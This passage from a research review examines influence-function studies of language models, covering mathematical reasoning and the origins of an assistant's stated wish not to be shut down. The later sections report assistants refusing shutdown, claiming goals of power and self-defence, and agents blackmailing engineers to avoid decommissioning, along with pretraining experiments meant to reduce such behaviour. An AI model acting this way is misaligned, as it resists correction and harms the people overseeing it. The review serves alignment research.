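Mathematics allows a more precise version of the question about abstraction, because a problem has both an answer and a method for reaching it. A model that solves a problem step by step might be combining memorized results or applying a method it learned from worked examples with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues concluded that models apply a learned method on simple problems. Their rankings of training documents fit that conclusion, but other explanations account for some of the fit, and they did not test the conclusion by changing the pretraining data.

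### Two models and 100 queries

Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that were pretrained on the same text. Scoring all of it was impractical, so they drew six documents at random from every training batch. This gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, in roughly the same mixture as the full corpus.

Each model had 40 reasoning queries. Twenty asked for the slope of the line through two points and were the same for both models. The other 20 were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. For each model, the team chose only tasks it got right at least 80 percent of the time. Another 40 queries asked for facts, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, which the team picked so that the model got half right and half wrong.

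The last 20 queries were controls, which look like the others but can be answered without reasoning or recall. One is "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Another gives the name and height of the tallest mountain on an invented planet, then asks for both.

The scores involve more approximations than those of Grosse and colleagues. The answers and query gradients came from the instruction-tuned models, while the curvature and document gradients came from the base models. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the team also split the curvature matrices into four blocks instead of two. On a model with 124 million parameters, scores computed with four blocks and compressed query gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the uncompressed scores, so these two approximations probably change the scores little.

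### Agreement between questions on the same task

A document that teaches a method should help with every question that uses the method, whatever the numbers. Ruis and colleagues therefore took pairs of queries and calculated the correlation between their scores over all 5 million documents. To judge how high a correlation had to be to mean something, they found the highest one that any query in a group had with a query of another kind (0.30 for slopes on the larger model) and counted the pairs within the group that exceeded it:

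| Model | Queries | Pairs above the comparison level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion | Two-step sums | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 7 billion | Facts | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35 billion | Slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 35 billion | Linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 35 billion | Facts | 0 of 780 | Not above the level |

The control queries rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any two questions about slopes get similar scores because they share words such as "slope" and "line". On the smaller model, the slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with one another and only 0.05 with the controls that imitate them. The linear equations averaged only 0.16, less than the 0.38 between two controls that need no reasoning, one about children in a bus and the other about marbles in a jar. The team concluded that superficial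 similarities explain most of the agreement among the linear equations, which leaves three of the four combinations of model and task as evidence for procedures.

The controls do not rule out shared formatting as an explanation for the correlations. Answers to the same kind of reasoning question often follow a template, while the controls' answers are shorter and more varied. On the larger model, two slope questions with a correlation of 0.89 have answers that are identical except for the numbers. On the smaller model, two slope questions with the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one reply had fewer line breaks.

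A little algebra shows why a template matters so much. The query gradient is a sum over the tokens of the answer, so a document's score is also a sum: a part $T$ from the words that both answers share, and a part $N$ from the numbers, which differ. If these parts vary independently across documents, and $N$ has the same variance for both questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

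$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(N)}$$

On this simplified account, a correlation of 0.89 means that 89 percent of the variance in the scores comes from the shared words. Those words describe a procedure ("change in y" divided by "change in x"), so the result is compatible with the team's interpretation. But it is mostly evidence about how the model learned to write out a slope calculation, rather than how it learned that 19 − 62 is −43. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers hardly affected the correlations, and suggested that the attention layers, which their calculation leaves out, may process the numbers. Scoring only the tokens that contain a computed number would separate the arithmetic from the skill of writing out the procedure.

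The two models' scores were also nearly uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 36 prompts that both received and 0.03 for slopes. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, where both models wrote exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues link the low correlations to the finding that larger models draw on more abstract text. Another possibility is that much of each ranking is noise or depends on details of the particular model. Either way, it is hard to say which documents teach slopes in general when two models trained on the same text rank them almost independently.

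### Influence per document

Ruis and colleagues also compared the size of the scores, after dividing each by the answer's information content. Documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and that influence varied less from question to question, especially for the larger model. The team took this as a sign that reasoning draws a little on each of many general documents, while recalling a fact depends on a few specific ones.

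The spread of influence within each ranking complicates the claim that mathematical reasoning rests on documents that demonstrate procedures. For the larger model's correct answers, influence fell off more steeply with rank for reasoning than for facts, so the top documents held a larger share of the total. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, and they also considered noise as an explanation. For the slope question with the steepest curve, the most influential document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati.

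### Where the answers rank

If a model retrieves answers, documents that contain those answers should influence it. The team searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query, using keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. They also counted an answer as found if its steps were spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Model | Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 |
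|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion | 30% | None |

(The 7.4 percent stands for two queries. That would be 5 percent of all 40, so the team must have used a smaller denominator.)

This contrast matters only if the sample contained answers. For the larger model, the team found no complete answer to any reasoning query anywhere they looked, so the absence of answers from the top 500 documents is not evidence about how that model reasons. For the smaller model, they found complete answers to three arithmetic queries. Two were in the top 500, and the third was spread over documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, and they do not favor the claim that answers rank low.

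The better evidence concerns single steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, the team found the result of a step in a document that ranked outside the top 500 for influence. They found 43 documents containing a step of a reasoning answer for the smaller model, and 9 of these (21 percent) ranked in the top 1,000. Documents that stated a factual answer ranked that high about twice as often (35 of 73, or 48 percent).

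Even so, a low rank does not prove that the model never memorized the answer. A model is unlikely to have stored the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), but there are only about 10,000 subtractions of one number under 100 from another, and a large corpus probably contains most of them many times. One more page with 5 − 3 = 2 would then barely change the model, just as another copy of the opening line of *Anna Karenina* barely changed Grosse and colleagues' largest model. This explanation is an inference, and the factual queries count somewhat against it. The height of Everest is also on a great many pages, yet the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 for that query contained the answer.

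Some documents contain both an answer and a method. One worksheet on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 and ranked second for the query (5 − 3) × 12. It also ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, most of which do not involve that subtraction, so it is a good example of what the team means by procedural knowledge. By contrast, a list of trivia questions that ranked first for the Everest query was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual queries.

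### Slope formulas and program code

The slope queries give the most direct evidence for procedures. The team looked for documents that show how to calculate a slope, as a formula or as a program. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 queries on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. There were 20 different documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Such documents must be a tiny share of the 5 million, so chance cannot explain their high ranking.

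The results for linear equations look different. The team asked the larger Cohere model to label how each of the top 500 documents related to its query. For linear equations, the most common label by far was for mathematics that contains such equations without solving them. The model used it more than five times as often as the label for mathematics that solves one. The label closest to the team's claim was "reasoning traces", for documents that set out several steps towards an answer, but the team dropped it because the model had applied it to almost every document.

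Ruis and colleagues sorted the documents by source and saw evidence that code matters for mathematical reasoning. For the smaller model, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning queries as in the training data. For the larger model, they were 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common as expected further down the ranking.

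Two of the paper's results weaken this. Code was as overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that make the answer less likely, as it was at the top, so the rankings do not show that code helps on balance. Code and StackExchange pages were also overrepresented for the reasoning controls, which need no mathematics. Code may have large effects on any answer set out in short, structured lines.

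### Could the decisive documents be missing?

Ruis and colleagues raise the possibility that the model relies on rare documents their sample missed. In that case, everything they ranked was relatively unimportant, which would reverse their conclusion. This is a real concern because the sample is small. If the corpus had a trillion tokens, the 2.5 billion sampled would be 0.25 percent of it, and a document that appeared ten times would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of being in the sample.

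They consider this explanation unlikely, for three reasons.

- **The top documents are relevant, and many answers to steps are in the sample without ranking high.** This is a good reply for two-step sums on the smaller model. For slopes and linear equations, the team found the answers to only three steps outside the top 500, so there was almost nothing that could have ranked high. Relevant documents near the top also don't show that more influential ones are absent from the sample.
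- **The correlations between questions are highly significant.** With 5 million documents, a correlation of 0.003 would already pass the significance level the team reports, so significance means little here. The size of the correlations matters more, and for slopes they are large. They show that common documents affect similar questions in similar ways, which could be true even if rarer documents had larger effects.
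- **The control queries do not show the same pattern.** This makes it unlikely that the topic alone produced the correlations, but it has no bearing on what the sample left out.

Their most convincing argument is that a model is unlikely to have learned to add, subtract and multiply small numbers from a handful of rare pages, because such arithmetic is among the most common things in any large body of text. The rare-document explanation would be a more serious objection to a claim about advanced mathematics, where the relevant text is scarce.

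### Retraining on fine-tuning data

Ruis and colleagues did run retraining tests, but on fine-tuning data. They ranked the examples by influence on 50 validation questions, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained. For comparison, they also tested removing random examples and removing those ranked highest by TracIn, which here amounts to a plain dot product of gradients. They averaged each result over five runs.

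The main tests used a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters and two reading-comprehension datasets. DROP requires some counting, addition and subtraction, and the model writes short answers. RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, gradient similarity | Accuracy, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (8,000 examples) | 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
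| | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE (10,000 examples) | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Removing influential examples always hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, by up to 19 percentage points on DROP. EK-FAC did better here than when Luo and colleagues deleted influential examples to change how often models abstain. EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is much less certain. The advantage was 5 points with 2,000 DROP examples removed, about the size of the variation between runs, and gradient similarity did slightly better with 1,000 removed. A smaller test with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text showed a clearer advantage for influence functions, but it measured only how well the model predicted the text.

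These tests show that EK-FAC can find fine-tuning examples that matter for accuracy, but they don't check its rankings of pretraining documents. The fine-tuning sets had at most 10,000 examples, nearly all in the same format as the test questions, and DROP answers are only a word or two long, so the model doesn't write out a procedure. The obvious next step is to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model on an altered subset of pretraining data, which the team describes as too expensive. Outside researchers can't do this for these models either, because the pretraining data is proprietary.

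### Changing the reasoning data in open models

Other researchers have altered the mathematical text or code that open models learn from. Most were not testing influence rankings, but their results bear on whether a model learns procedures.

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to score the influence of the long worked solutions used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning, while easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. Based on these results, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset at 17,000 examples. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10 to 20 percent, or from three to six of its 30 questions.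 On MATH500, a larger test, accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.2 percent.

Kou and colleagues also made the opposite change to check the direction of the effect. It lowered the scores on MATH500 and on programming, as the influence scores implied, but like the original change it raised the AIME score, to 13 percent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, each change raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 13.3 to 23.3 percent. The AIME gains are therefore poor evidence that the influence scores were right.

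A second experiment by the same team comes closer to testing the role of procedures because it removes procedural text, though only from fine-tuning data. Many of the worked solutions try another approach after reaching the right answer, and the influence scores suggested that these passages help. When the team cut them and fine-tuned again, accuracy fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 percent on programming, as predicted. The team did not compare this with cutting the same amount of other text.

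Two studies added worked solutions during pretraining. The first, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), describes a version of the open model OLMo-2-1B trained with school-level mathematics problems in place of 0.09 percent of the original data. The new model did much better on such problems than the original, and it solved some that needed more steps than any it had seen. A program generated the problems using arithmetic modulo 23, so the model could hardly have found the answers elsewhere. This is strong evidence that a small amount of text demonstrating a procedure can teach a model to extend it. The study doesn't show that ordinary web pages teach models to calculate slopes in the same way, or that influence functions would have found the text responsible.

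In the second, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied the share of worked solutions directly. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of general mathematical web text mixed with worked solutions, and measured the loss on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
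|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

A modest share of worked solutions helped, but too large a share hurt badly, probably because the same 277 million tokens of solutions then repeated about 36 times. This experiment tests only part of the claim, whether worked solutions help at all. It measures how well a model predicts the text of a solution, so a model could improve by learning what solutions look like without solving more problems correctly.

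Huang and colleagues separated methods from facts more cleanly in an artificial world of 32 people and 32 relationships. The training text stated every relationship on its own, but the examples of multi-step reasoning used only some of them. Each test question required at least one relationship that no reasoning example had used. In every setting they showed, models trained on a mixture of single facts and reasoning examples did better than models trained on either alone. So a model can learn to chain facts from some examples and apply the method to facts it has only seen alone. Ruis and colleagues propose this kind of learning, but Huang and colleagues showed it in a far simpler setting than web text.

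Surface features of the training text can also matter a great deal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Its mid-training, a late stage of training, includes worked reasoning, and 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples at that stage open with "Okay". The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of the mid-training data and retrained from the same checkpoint, with the same seed and data order. They then made each model begin its answers with "Chicken". The model trained on the original text solved 2.4 percent of 500 mathematics problems, and the model trained on the edited text solved 37.2 percent.

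The experiment shows that a model's use of a method can depend on an arbitrary word that preceded it in training. It does not test where the methods came from, because the edit left the mathematics in the training data unchanged. The dependence on wording is a reason for caution about the formatting effects in the Cohere rankings. A document may score high because it makes a worked solution more likely to start, not because the model learns the steps from it. When Kou and colleagues split their scores by token, openings such as "Okay, so I" were often among the most influential.

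Several groups have tested the claim about code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran the best-controlled of these experiments. They pretrained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of web text and code, with five random seeds per mixture. When they held the total at 132 billion tokens, accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose until code made up 40 to 50 percent of the data, then tended to fall. The effect was larger for longer numbers. More code made the models worse at some questions about language and general knowledge.

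Earlier comparisons point the same way but are harder to interpret. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) finds that a model trained with code did better on most reasoning tasks than one trained without it. However, Petty and colleagues point out that the model trained with code had also seen far more text, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that training on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion tokens of mathematics gave a score of 21.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 20.5 percent for the mathematics alone. Mixing the same code and mathematics gave only 17.6 percent.

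These experiments support the view that code helps with arithmetic, which the influence rankings alone could not establish. But they treat code as a single category, so they do not show whether models learn from its procedures, its regular structure or its many numbers. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that left out one pretraining dataset at a time. Removing a collection of general educational web pages reduced performance the most across mathematics, code and general knowledge. A whole dataset contains too many kinds of text for its removal to show much about the role of procedures.

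Two papers that sound relevant address different questions. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), "procedural" describes abstract data that exposes a model to algorithmic structure before ordinary pretraining, not text that explains how to solve a problem. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares explanations of methods with statements of facts, and the methods helped models more. But the researchers put these passages in the prompt, so the result concerns what models can use from a prompt, not what they learned in training.

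No published experiment appears to have removed the documents that demonstrate a particular procedure from a model's pretraining data and measured whether the model could still carry it out. Calculating slopes would be a good test case because the formula is easy to search for. Researchers could pretrain an open model three times, removing the same number of pages each time. The first run would leave out pages that show how to calculate a slope, the second would leave out pages that contain the subtractions and divisions the test questions need, and the third would leave out random pages. If Ruis and colleagues are right, the model from the first run should be the worst at slopes. Removing only the highest-ranked pages would also test the influence scores, but the model might still learn the formula from the many other pages on the topic.

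## Does a chatbot's stated wish not to be shut down come from text about AI?

Grosse and colleagues also examined three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant spoke as an AI with goals of its own. They concluded that the assistant was imitating its training text and found no reason to think it was planning. Later pretraining experiments partly support this account by showing that text about AI affects how a language model expects an AI to behave, at least in a small model answering simple questions. But the experiments did not test the passages identified by the influence scores, and they reveal little about why the assistant asked not to be shut down.

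### The three replies and their top passages

In the shutdown query, the user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys "living and learning" and wants to continue for as long as possible.

In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production. The request alludes to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at everyone else's expense.

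In the superintelligent query, the user only asks what the assistant's goals are. The assistant answers that it wants to become superintelligent, gain resources and power, and defend itself against threats from humans. According to Grosse and colleagues, this version of the assistant played a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) in many situations, though it often added that the role was unrealistic or unethical.

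For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages mostly matched the wording of the replies. The top ten for the shutdown query include a history of the Anglican Church in America, spam comments advertising CBD oil, and an article about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing". The top passage for the paperclips query repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times. The passage shown for the superintelligent query is jumbled text about computer games in which players gather resources and defend themselves against "other hostile players".

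The lists for the 52-billion-parameter model look very different. These are its ten most influential passages for the shutdown query:

| Rank | Passage | Apparent link to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the crew is about to leave the computer Hal | An AI that seems lonely |
| 2 | A man dying of thirst in a desert | Human survival |
| 3 | Geometric shapes discussing creatures that live on a line | None evident |
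| 4 | A political commentary on a US intelligence report about jihadists | The phrase "the continuation of" |
| 5 | A chatbot's scripted answers, such as that it has no fear | An AI discussing feelings, which it denies having |
| 6 | An alien mind deciding whether to spare humanity | Survival, and the phrase "continue existing" |
| 7 | A household AI that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good | An AI that overrules a person |
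| 8 | A dealership that never received payment for a truck | None evident |
| 9 | An online thread in which people talk to a machine from space | A machine as a character |
| 10 | An argument that no one can be forced to donate bone marrow or carry a pregnancy | Consent |

Grosse and colleagues describe the influential passages for this query as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often with some desire for self-preservation. The ten passages fit that description loosely. Four involve a talking machine, but no AI in them refuses to be switched off. Grosse and colleagues say that Hal pleads with the crew to stay, but in the passage Hal regrets that the crew can't stay and asks for their reasons. Two of the ten have no evident link to the query, and the political commentary seems to share only a phrase with it.

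For the other two queries, the team reports that the top passages were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Three of the five passages printed for the paperclips query fit that description: a review of a computer game in which the player is an AI making paperclips, an article about machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves, and an explanation of why an AI with almost any goal would seek power. The other two are about the idea that we live in a computer simulation and the abolition of suffering. The passage printed for the superintelligent query is the essay about the coffee-fetching robot, which also ranked first in the middle layers.

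The crowdworkers did not rate any of these three queries, so the descriptions are the team's own. They rated the query about trading favors between modules, and three of the six top passages for the largest model were about AI. The others included an article on emissions trading and a story about a slug that believes it is a snail. The shutdown list is also probably unstable because its scores are heavy-tailed, and a larger scan might well have found a passage that ranked above the one about Hal.

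### From similar passages to imitation

The argument for imitation has five steps.

1. **Many mechanisms could produce such a reply.** At one extreme, a model stitches phrases together without regard to their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in psychological detail, or works out a plan to achieve that character's goals. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of character tend to act without understanding why.
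2. **The top passages for the largest model show or describe similar behavior**, mostly in different words.
3. **The model was not copying sentences**, as the team's search for copied text had already indicated.
4. **Planning should have left different traces.** If the plea had served some further goal, the team would have expected to see influential passages about complex plans. It saw none.
5. **Imitation is the simpler explanation.** By Occam's razor, there is no need to suppose that the model was planning.

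The fourth step is the weakest, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. A model could have learned to plan from many documents, each with too little influence to reach the top of the list. Suppose 100 passages about AI each score 0.05 for a reply, and a million passages that teach a little about planning each score 0.00001. The passages about AI then add 5 to the reply's log-probability and the planning passages add 10, but a researcher reading the top of the list would see only the passages about AI. The team therefore calls its results weak evidence against planning and says it could not rule planning out directly.

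The method may also be poorly suited to detecting planning, because a capacity to plan would probably depend on complex circuits, whose formation influence scores are likely to miss. A lack of influential passages about planning would therefore be expected whether the model could not plan or had learned to plan in a way the method missed.

Some of the passages identified as influential fit both accounts. The essay about the coffee robot explains that a machine cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, and so has a reason to protect itself. A model could learn from this that AIs resist being switched off and repeat the pattern, or it could learn the reasoning and apply it to a goal of its own. The essay's influence score would be high in either case.

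The paperclips query is a poor test of hidden motives because the user asked the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent, and playing that part was a reasonable way to follow the instruction. The superintelligent query is more informative, since the user only asked about goals. But the influence scores cover only pretraining, so they cannot explain why fine-tuning left the assistant inclined to present itself as a power-hungry AI.

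### Text about AI and stories about people

The finding combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that text about AI, whether fiction or articles about risk, shapes how a model behaves when it speaks as an AI. The second is that stories about human survival also shape this behavior. Grosse and colleagues treat the story of the man in the desert as a striking example of abstract generalization, because the model's stated wish to avoid shutdown seems to come from a human's survival instinct.

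The evidence for the claim about human stories is thin. It consists mainly of the desert passage and a text in which a chronically ill person's organs and moods argue with one another. In the text about illness, Depression asks whether they can "just stop breathing", although the narrator says at the end that she always makes it through. That text came from the word-matching search that the team considered biased. Both passages are about a struggle to go on living, but so is much human literature, and a search of 10 million sequences will find some of it.

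### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the claim about AI text by changing the training data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a stage called midtraining. The models differed in the text about AI that they saw:

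- **Unfiltered.** This model saw the ordinary mixture of text.
- **Filtered.** A blocklist removed general discussion of AI, along with text that mentions intelligent non-human characters, such as Hal, in a negative light. This took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the rest.
- **Misaligned documents added.** About 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action.
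- **Aligned documents added.** The same share consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs face similar choices and behave well.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, which ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction.

To measure the effect, the team used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The team wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. This let the team check whether any effect extended to situations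 the documents didn't cover.

These figures show how often each model, when told that it was an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action before any further training:

| Model | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that text about AI matters. Trained without most of that text, it chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points less often on one set of questions and 18 points less often on the other. This result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether a passage resembles a reply.

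The misaligned documents had only a weak effect. They raised the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent, but a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half of the time, so the model went from slightly better than chance to about chance. The effect did not carry over to the textbook questions. This may be because ordinary web text already contains so many stories about dangerous AIs that another 1 percent adds little, though the experiment does not test this.

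Adding aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. This shows that such documents can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show that text about AI caused the original misaligned answers. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model learned more from these examples than it would have by never reading about such choices.

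Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their error bars cover changes in the wording of the prompt, not variation between training runs. The questions are also simple, and choosing between two written options is very different from refusing a shutdown in conversation or acting to prevent one. They acknowledge both problems and say that their models are not capable enough for more realistic tests.

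### What survived further training

Chatbots go through a good deal of training after pretraining, so Tice and colleagues trained all four models further on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model that had seen the aligned documents.

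After the further training, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, contrary to what the imitation account might suggest. The team suggests that a model that has seen more bad behavior early on may be easier to train away from it. Synthetic documents changed the answers more when the team added them only near the end of pretraining than when it spread them throughout, and misaligned documents added late did leave the model more misaligned after further training. Influence scores do not account for this timing.

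OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same idea on a much stronger model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. The misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues had used made the model less aligned in situations close to those the documents described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reinforcement learning. The effects of training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not carry over to more realistic tests in conversation and with agents (AI systems that act by using tools).

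In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

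The team then trained models on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about AIs that behave according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Misbehavior fell significantly, even though the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate test, improvements from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

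Different kinds of reinforcement learning might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a model keeps what it learned from the documents, though neither has tested this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, which does not particularly reinforce what the model learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used training environments that target harmlessness, which encourage the same behavior as the documents. Outside researchers cannot settle the question on these models because both are closed.

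Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely learned to expect misbehaving AIs from science fiction. Their experiment does not establish this, because they added good stories and did not remove the bad ones. They also cut misbehavior on their tests to almost zero without any stories about AI, by training Claude on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma. They say they are still uncertain what stories need to contain to work.

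### Objections to the role of pretraining text

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about future AI, makes a broader objection in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and that later training matters much more. As evidence, it notes that Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the robots of fiction. It also cites Hu's 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which training on fake documents about Claude cheating at tasks made Claude cheat more. Even simple further training on the model's behavior removed nearly all of the effect.

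The group offers another explanation for power-seeking. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards success, so it may teach a model to seek whatever helps it succeed, including resources and freedom from interference. In that case, text about AI would have little to do with power-seeking. The influence scores cannot test this explanation because it concerns later training.

The objection fits the results for misaligned documents, whose effects mostly faded with further training, both at OpenAI and in the study that Tice and colleagues did largely at Geodesic Research. It fits less well with that study's aligned documents, which still made a difference of 25 percentage points after further training. But that training did not include reinforcement learning on hard problems, the kind of training Tice and colleagues expect to matter most.

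*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative post, raises the concern that synthetic stories about good AIs might teach a more capable model to distrust the developers who wrote them, if the model knows a great deal about its own situation. This concern is about whether the stories would keep working as a remedy, and it does not conflict with the evidence that text about AI affects today's models.

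### A category of text is not a ranking

Even if text about AI shapes a model's behavior, the influence scores may not have found the right passages. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to choose what to remove and calculated no influence scores. Their filter removed news about machine learning, technical papers, warnings about AI risk and stories about evil robots together, so the experiment cannot show whether a scene with Hal matters more than an article about the paperclip thought experiment. It also cannot show whether the ten highest-scoring passages for the 52-billion-parameter model mattered more than ten passages about AI picked at random.

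The study's data and models are public, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could score the unfiltered training data for influence on the misaligned answers, then train one model without the highest-ranked documents about AI and another without an equal number of randomly chosen documents about AI. If the scores are useful, the first model should give fewer misaligned answers than the second. Tice and colleagues suggest using data attribution to find which documents have the greatest effect.

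The filtering experiment barely tested the claim about human survival stories. The blocklist targeted AI and hostile non-human characters, so a story about a man dying in a desert would normally have stayed in the filtered data. The model trained on the filtered data still chose the misaligned action in 22 to 31 percent of cases. Stories about people could be one reason, and guessing could be another, since a model that did not understand a question would pick the misaligned action half the time.

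The results on ethical advice give some indirect support to the idea that lessons about people can transfer to an AI's own conduct. Claude behaved better when facing a dilemma itself after training on conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. But learning to reason about a user's ethical problem is different from picking up a fear of death from fiction. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to vary the amount of human survival fiction in the training data while holding the text about AI constant, then ask the models about shutdown.

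### Why the 2023 evidence does not settle newer agents' motives

AI agents from several developers have since resisted shutdown in some tests, including by blackmail. The 2023 passages cannot explain why, because Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models and a chatbot's written replies, while newer agents take actions and have had much more training after pretraining. The argument that imitation is the simpler explanation also has to be reassessed for more capable systems. It relied on the team's 2023 judgment that detailed simulation and sophisticated planning were rather implausible "at current capability levels".

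An agent's written reasoning does not resolve the question either. In one of the blackmail scenarios, a model instructed to serve American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve them afterward. This reasoning could come from planning to protect a goal or from imitating an AI in a thriller. An agent imitating a story about blackmail could still do harm, because it would still send the threat.

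Filtered pretraining could help separate the two explanations. If a capable agent resisted shutdown without ever having read about AIs that do, imitation of AI characters would be a poor explanation, although the agent might still be imitating people. The models Tice and colleagues trained are too small for this test because they can't use tools or carry out long tasks.

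## Did training experiments confirm the finding about word order?

Training experiments confirmed the finding for short statements of fact. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sentence strongly influences a completion only when the words that match the prompt come before the words that match the completion. Within two months, two other groups trained models on facts stated in one order and found that the models could not answer questions that needed the other order. Unlike the claims about abstraction, procedures and shutdown, this one concerns the order of words within a sentence, which researchers can change freely.

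### Scoring sentences about an invented country

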